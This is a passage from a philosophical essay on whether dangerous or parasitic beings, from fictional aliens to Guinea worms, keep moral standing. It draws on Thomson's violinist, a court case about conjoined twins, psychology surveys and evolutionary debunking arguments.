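This is an improvement, and it treats harmless beings almost as the baseline view does. It also reverses the result for the weak people in the valley, who lost protection as their neighbors grew stronger. Under the revised rule, the stronger we are, the more beings we can safely live beside, and the more of them count. But her moral weight would then depend on the lock. If it rusted through, she would count for nothing until somebody fixed it, and a keeper who was tired of her could end his obligations to her by neglecting the repair. It is more natural to say that a broken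 lock gives him a strong reason to defend himself but doesn't change how much her interests count.

### Who should pay for another host

If a thinking parasite counts for its own sake, we have some reason to look for a way it could live without harming anyone. *Sympathy for the Model*, by Dearnaley, proposes cloned flesh without nerves as a host for the Guinea worm. If this worked, a Yeerk or a Tlic would benefit much more than the worm would.

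Thomson's two versions of the violinist suggest how much one person must do for the parasites. It would be indecent to refuse to give a few cells from which a laboratory could grow such tissue, since that is like lending your kidneys for an hour. But nobody has to serve as a host until the tissue is ready, which is like spending nine months or nine years in bed. The parasites may therefore have to wait, and some may die unless they find volunteers, which is harsh, but the alternative is to let them take people by force.

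Kidney patients already have an artificial host, the dialysis machine, which cleans their blood as your kidneys would clean the violinist's. Dialysis was scarce and expensive when Thomson wrote. In 1972 the US Congress extended public health insurance to nearly everyone with permanent kidney failure, so taxpayers now bear much of the cost. That seems fair when nobody is to blame, because it spreads a large cost over many people instead of singling out whoever happens to have the right blood.

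When someone is to blame, they should bear the burden first. The Society of Music Lovers owes the violinist a machine and you compensation. Yeerks who conquered other species should bear the burden before their former hosts do. A party that can help with very little sacrifice may also have a duty to do so. In *Animorphs*, another species has a technology that can turn a Yeerk permanently into a different animal, and Yeerks who surrender can accept this change after the war. The technology's owners had earlier guarded it closely for a good military reason, since the Yeerks could have used it as a weapon. That reason did not apply equally to Yeerks like Aftran, who had already given up their hosts.

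The Tlic are harder to judge. They didn't choose to need hosts, but they hold nearly all the power and take nearly all the benefit, so they should bear most of the burden. They ought to look for animals that tolerate the eggs, and meanwhile make sure no host faces the grubs alone.

If the Tlic succeeded, they would no longer need the Terrans. On the contingent view, the Terrans could then lose their protection, because the peace rests largely on their usefulness as hosts. A Terran who believed the Tlic held that view would have a reason to sabotage the research that could spare his children. On the baseline view, the Tlic would still owe the Terrans decent treatment, and both sides could welcome the discovery.

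The contingent view gives us a prudent reason to look for other hosts if peace would take fewer resources than war. Suppose exterminating a parasitic species would take 10 units of resources and developing artificial hosts would take 12. Prudence alone favors extermination. If we add even a small weight for the thousands of thinking beings who would otherwise die, we should spend the extra 2 units.

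### Whether invented cases decide the question in advance

A critic could object that an author who invents a case also shapes our reaction to it. Butler made T'Gatoi velvety, affectionate and frightened of guns, and nobody has portrayed the Guinea worm so sympathetically. The story of the last parasite has a different fault, because readers have to accept that nobody will ever find out and that the prisoner can never escape, although real keepers are never certain of either. A reader who condemns the keeper may be responding to what cruelty usually leads to, even though the story rules those consequences out.

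The warning is fair, but authors have less control over readers than the objection assumes. Later in Yudkowsky's story, a third and much more powerful species proposes to end the conflict by altering both humans and Babyeaters. In one ending humanity submits, and in the other, which Yudkowsky labeled the true one, humans destroy one of their own colonies to escape. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* reports that one of the most common reactions is to prefer the ending in which humanity submits. The novelist Peter Watts, in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, observed that even the crew have trouble saying what is wrong with eating babies.

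According to *Resisting Colonialist Politics Through Sex-Role Reversal* (2025), Butler described "Bloodchild" as, among other things, a romance between two different beings. Confluence's *What form of symbiosis do the Terrans and Tlics* argues instead that T'Gatoi manipulates Gan.

We can also change one feature of a case and keep the rest, as Thomson did when she shortened nine months to an hour. If our judgment changes, that feature probably matters. To test whether our judgment depends on T'Gatoi's charm, we can replace her with a cold, ugly Tlic who keeps the same promises. I may like this Tlic less, but I don't think I could torment her for fun.

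In 2000 the Court of Appeal in London considered a real case that was nearly as strange, involving conjoined twins it called Jodie and Mary. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, so she depended on the blood that Jodie's heart pumped for both of them. Surgeons could save Jodie only by an operation that would kill Mary, and without it both would probably have died within months. One judge described Mary's way of living as parasitic but held that her life had the same worth as Jodie's. The court allowed the operation without denying Mary's standing, much as Thomson allows someone to disconnect the violinist without denying his. No court has had to consider the last member of a hostile species, so we have less reason to be confident in our judgment about the keeper.

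## How people judge the standing of harmful beings

Philosophers usually test cases like the keeper's prisoner on themselves and their readers. Psychologists have asked larger groups similar questions and found that people give less consideration to animals, aliens and human beings they see as dangerous. Dearnaley's claim that nobody values Guinea worms was a guess about such attitudes. The experiments give it some support, but the attitudes they measured don't quite fit his theory.

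### Harmfulness apart from sentience and intelligence

Psychologists used to explain judgments of standing by the kind of mind that people see in a creature. They distinguished Experience, the capacity to feel, from Agency, the capacity to think, plan and act. Theriault and Young (2014) explain that earlier researchers linked Agency to moral responsibility and Experience to moral rights. Sytsma and Machery (2012), in *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, argued from a series of experiments that people treat each as a separate reason to grant standing. They used Agency to mean a complex way of thinking and living, including language, creativity and culture. They suggested that this explains why philosophers have split into two traditions, roughly Bentham's and Kant's, with each developing one part of what people ordinarily think.

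In *Cruel nature*, Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014) argued that a harmful disposition affects judgments of moral standing as much as intelligence or the capacity to suffer does, and sometimes more. They ran four online surveys of Americans. In one, participants rated photographs of wild and domestic animals, and in another they read about an alien species whose traits the researchers varied. In both, participants gave harmful creatures less standing, whatever their intelligence or capacity to suffer. Faunalytics' *Cruel Nature* summarizes the surveys for animal advocates.

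As suggested earlier, people may ignore the Guinea worm because they assume it feels little or nothing. If people react to the worm as these participants reacted to harmful aliens, proof that it can suffer would change their attitude less than its defenders might hope.

The other two surveys asked about a stray dog in the participant's own neighborhood. One found that participants gave the dog lower standing because of its harmful disposition, rather than its capacity to act on that disposition. The other compared the dog's behavior toward people with its behavior toward other dogs, and the researchers concluded that participants cared mainly about human welfare.

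The concern for human welfare fits the contingent view, which makes a being's moral weight depend on its relation to us. The result about disposition fits it less well. In Dearnaley's example, a tiger regains its weight in the zoo because it can no longer hurt anyone, although it is as fierce as before. If people judge by disposition, a vicious dog too feeble to bite should still lose standing. Someone who bases moral weight on alliances could reply that character is a better guide than present strength to who will make a safe ally. That reply doesn't help someone who bases moral weight on feasible coexistence, because we can safely live beside a feeble dog whatever it would like to do to us.

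### A beetle and a mugger

Susan Opotow uses "scope of justice" to mean the boundary within which we think fairness and moral rules apply. In "Animals and the Scope of Justice" (1993), she gave participants different descriptions of a beetle, varying its similarity to people, its usefulness and how severely it conflicted with human interests. According to In-Mind's *Justice seems not to be for all*, participants who read that the beetle was harmful and expendable showed less concern for it.

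Opotow's *Predicting Protection* (1994) later tested whether similarity, usefulness and need change whom people include in the scope of justice, and so how far they protect nature. In the study, 432 high school students allocated a resource. Opotow has usually measured inclusion by asking whether fairness applies to a creature, whether it should get a share of resources, and whether one would make sacrifices for it. Someone could refuse a beetle any share of resources and still object to a child pulling off its legs. That combination doesn't fit the word "boundary", which suggests that a creature is either in or out, as on the strong contingent view.

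People also judge dangerous human beings to have lower moral standing. For the first of six studies in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016) recruited 60 American adults online and told them about a 23-year-old man named John. Some participants read that John mugged people at night, often injuring them, and cheated on his girlfriend. Others read that he spent his nights providing food and shelter and was loyal to his girlfriend. A third group read only that he worked in retail.

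On a seven-point scale of harmfulness, participants rated John 5.99 on average when he was a mugger, 3.33 when he was a retail worker and 1.88 when he was a volunteer. The choice of story accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in these ratings. This is a very large effect on how harmful John seemed, but it doesn't measure how much standing he lost. Across all six studies, though, one of which asked about corporations, participants gave harmful agents less standing than others.

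Khamitov and his coauthors also found that participants thought harmful people less capable of things like planning and self-control, and that this helped explain their loss of standing. The last study suggested that participants held this view mostly because they inferred it from the harmful behavior, and less because they wanted to see the offender punished. Piazza's earlier team had found that an animal's harmful character itself lowered its standing, though they had defined agency more narrowly, as the capacity to achieve one's goals.

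The six studies repeat the main result with new subjects, but Piazza worked on both papers, so confirmation by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence. A mugger is guilty as well as dangerous, but a worm is never guilty, so the surveys on animals are closer to Dearnaley's example.

### What a low rating means

Psychologists treat moral standing as a matter of degree, so their scales measure something closer to moral weight. People who hold the strong contingent view would give dangerous beings a weight of zero, but we can't tell from an average rating whether anyone does. Suppose that on a scale from 1, "not at all", to 7, a friendly dog averages 6 and a dangerous dog 4. Everyone may have given the dangerous dog a 4, or 60 per cent may have given it a 6 and the other 40 per cent a 1 (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4). A large minority may hold the strong contingent view about dangerous dogs in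 the second case, but nobody does in the first.

The wording is also a problem. One item asked to what extent John "deserves to be protected from harm". A participant who chose a low number might think that John's victims are permitted to knock him down. That judgment is about his liability to harm, and it presupposes that he has standing. In 2003, the psychologists Carolyn Hafer and James Olson made a similar criticism of research on the scope of justice. People who approve of harsh treatment may think the target has earned it, in which case they are applying their idea of justice to the target rather than excluding the target from justice.

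A 2016 questionnaire by Crimston and colleagues comes closer to testing whether people give a being zero moral standing. Respondents place 30 entities, from relatives to trees, in an inner circle of moral concern, an outer circle, the fringes, or outside the boundary altogether. They tend to put villains such as murderers near the bottom, below many animals. But probably few of those who put a murderer outside the boundary would say that his guards may burn him for fun. To find out, a researcher would have to ask about gratuitous cruelty, as the earlier sections did with the leopard and the worm.

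### Recent evidence on sentience and species

Bastian Jaeger and Maarten Bosten surveyed 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines for *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing* (2026). Most earlier evidence came from Western participants. In every country, people's judgments of standing were more closely related to perceived sentience than to any other mental capacity, which suggests that the baseline view has support outside the West. This finding is compatible with the research on harm, because people can give sentience more weight than any other mental capacity and still count danger against a creature.

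In six studies with 2,217 participants, however, Caviola and colleagues found that most participants put humans ahead of animals, even when the animals were described as having equal or more advanced mental capacities (*Humans first*, 2022). Caviola and another team later reported that children in Western samples favored humans less than adults did, which suggests that people learn at least part of the preference as they grow up (*Becoming speciesist*, 2025).

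Judgments of standing also vary with diet. In the 2024 study *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern*, omnivores gave much higher standing to animals that people like, such as rabbits, than to animals that people dislike, such as rats. Vegetarians and vegans rated the two groups similarly. They may have thought harder about animals, or people who already felt this way may have been more likely to give up meat. In either case, a low opinion of disliked animals is not a fixed part of human psychology.

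### Why such judgments might have evolved

In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares children with apes, gives one of several evolutionary explanations for the link between danger and standing. He thinks early humans could no longer get enough food alone around 400,000 years ago and came to depend on partners. People who needed a partner to hunt were worse off when that partner was injured, so natural selection favored those who cared about their partners. A hunter who kept all the meat would have found nobody willing to hunt with him again, so partners also came to regard each other as equals who deserved a share. Much later, as groups grew and competed, people extended these attitudes to everyone who shared their culture.

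On this account, we should expect people to care most about those they depend on and least about those who threaten their group, as the surveys found. But Tomasello's hunters really care about their partners. Parental love evolved because it helped our ancestors' genes survive, but a parent who learns that her child is infertile doesn't stop loving him. Similarly, concern that evolved because people needed each other can outlast the need. This is a problem for Dearnaley, who infers from the evolutionary purpose of moral weight that we should withdraw it whenever it no longer serves that purpose.

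Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban use alliances mainly to explain friendship. In *The Alliance Hypothesis for Human Friendship* (2009), they propose that people choose friends partly to have supporters in future conflicts. In three studies, people ranked their ten closest friends largely by how highly they thought each friend ranked them. In *A solution to the mysteries of morality* (2013), they explain moral judgment as a way of choosing sides without relying on alliances.

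*The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment* (DeScioli, 2016) argues that moral judgment has to depend on what people do, regardless of who their friends are. Suppose two people in a band of 50 quarrel over food. If the other 48 all support their own friends, the band may split 25 against 25 and have a long, bloody fight. If they all support whoever is stronger, the fight is short, but the strong learn that they can rob anyone. If they all oppose whoever broke a shared rule, such as a rule against theft, the thief stands alone against 49, and a different person may be in the wrong next time.

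DeScioli also argues that theories of cooperation explain moral judgment poorly, because people condemn harmless acts and punish wrongdoers more for revenge than for deterrence. If he is right, Dearnaley's evolutionary account of morality is wrong. But DeScioli's own account doesn't favor the baseline view. It explains why people share rules about actions, but almost any rule would work if everyone used it, whether it forbade hurting any sentient creature or only allies.

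In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan (the critic of reciprocity from an earlier section) and Powell ask how moral concern spread beyond the group. They call a morality inclusivist if it rejects limits on standing based on race, nation or species, and doesn't grant standing to outsiders merely for strategic reasons. By this definition, the strong contingent view is not inclusivist even in a world where it protects every human being. Many evolutionary theorists think that morality evolved for cooperation within small groups, amid frequent and deadly conflict between groups. Some conservatives conclude from this that human nature will always resist wider concern.

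On Buchanan and Powell's theory, human hostility to outsiders is conditional, much as certain water fleas grow a protective helmet only if they detect traces of predators. The hostility is strongest where strangers are likely to bring violence or infection. On this view, inclusive morality can spread once governments, medicine and wealth have made such threats rare.

Safety plausibly helps inclusive morality to spread in most cases, but wide concern doesn't require it. Jains in ancient India strained insects out of their water at a time when infectious disease was common and many children died young. Safety doesn't guarantee wide concern either, since the richest and safest societies in history also run the largest factory farms.

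### Whether the causes of a judgment discredit it

A judgment can lose credibility once we learn what caused it. If I find out that I distrust my neighbor only because he resembles a villain in a film, I should stop relying on that distrust. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. One such argument is directed against the contingent view:

1. People give a being less standing when they see it as a threat.
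2. Whether a being threatens us has no bearing on whether it matters for its own sake.
3. So we shouldn't trust the judgment that dangerous beings have no standing.

A defender of alliances can answer with a similar argument against the baseline view:

1. People extend concern to all sentient beings mostly when they are safe.
2. Whether we are safe has no bearing on whether those beings matter.
3. So we shouldn't trust the judgment that all sentient beings have standing.

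Each argument has a weak second premise. On the contingent view, a being's moral weight is reduced because it threatens us, so the first argument assumes that the contingent view is false. A defender of the baseline view can answer the second argument by saying that safety helps people judge well. Someone running from a dog can't easily consider its interests, and can do so better at home afterward. The defender of alliances will reply that people who are safe at home forget how dangerous dogs can be.

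We can make progress by looking for mistakes that both sides would recognize. One is a false belief about the creature, such as underestimating an offender's mind because he has done something cruel. On either view, people should correct it. Piazza and his colleagues warn that sensational news stories exaggerate how ferocious some predators are. Another mistake may be giving a creature less standing because of a disposition it has no power to act on. Anyone who bases moral weight on whether coexistence is feasible should regard this as an error, so the more attractive form of the contingent view also has to reject part of what people ordinarily think.

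Correcting these mistakes would remove some, but probably not all, of the evidence for the judgment that parasites count for nothing. The Guinea worm does hurt people, and the survey participants gave harmful creatures lower moral standing without thinking that those creatures felt less.

The argument from sentience rests on the claim that pain gives others a reason to act, not on surveys, but some philosophers think evolution casts doubt even on that claim. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection shaped what we value by favoring attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce. She thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if this process had also led us to moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer replied that evolution can't easily explain concern for strangers, let alone mice, and that we are more likely to have reached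 such concern by reasoning.

A critic could use Buchanan and Powell's theory to explain impartial concern differently, as what human sympathy becomes when nothing threatens it. This explanation would not discredit the concern. Mathematics also flourishes where people have peace and leisure, and nobody doubts its theorems for that reason. The comparison is imperfect because mathematicians can check a proof, while moral philosophers have no method nearly as reliable.

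### If there is nothing for the attitudes to get wrong

Street instead concluded from her argument that values depend on the attitudes of those who value things, so there is no independent truth that evolution could have led us to miss. Dearnaley, who treats ethics as a kind of engineering, can say something similar. If morality consists only of evolved attitudes, parasites have no moral standing apart from those attitudes, so fear of parasites can't distort our view of their real standing. The debunking arguments against his view and the baseline view then both fail.

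This reply weakens Dearnaley's argument about the Guinea worm, which depends on the premise that people are *right* to give the worm no weight. If only attitudes exist, a Jain who spares worms has an unusual attitude but isn't mistaken. The example is then evidence about common opinion, which varies, as the difference between omnivores and vegetarians suggests.

Dearnaley also has to say which attitudes count, since both our harshness under threat and our generosity in safety come from evolved capacities. He would choose the attitudes that help a society survive. But Buchanan and Powell point out that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about its past, and a habit that protected hunters in the Pleistocene could be disastrous among states with nuclear weapons. Dearnaley could accept this and say that humans also evolved the ability to reflect on and revise their attitudes. However, people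 who reflect on why they would stop a child from burning a harmless animal may decide that the animal's pain was reason enough, and so come to hold the baseline view.

The hardest cases for this reply are those in which people treat other human beings as parasites. Nazi propaganda compared Jews to lice and described them as carriers of disease, appealing to the kind of fear that these theories describe. Dearnaley can say that the propaganda was false, which is a serious criticism, and that he detests it, as nearly everyone does. But he can't say that a persecutor who had all his facts right and held consistent attitudes would still be wrong about what his victims were owed. Many philosophers accept this consequence because they find it even harder to believe in moral truths that are independent of all attitudes.
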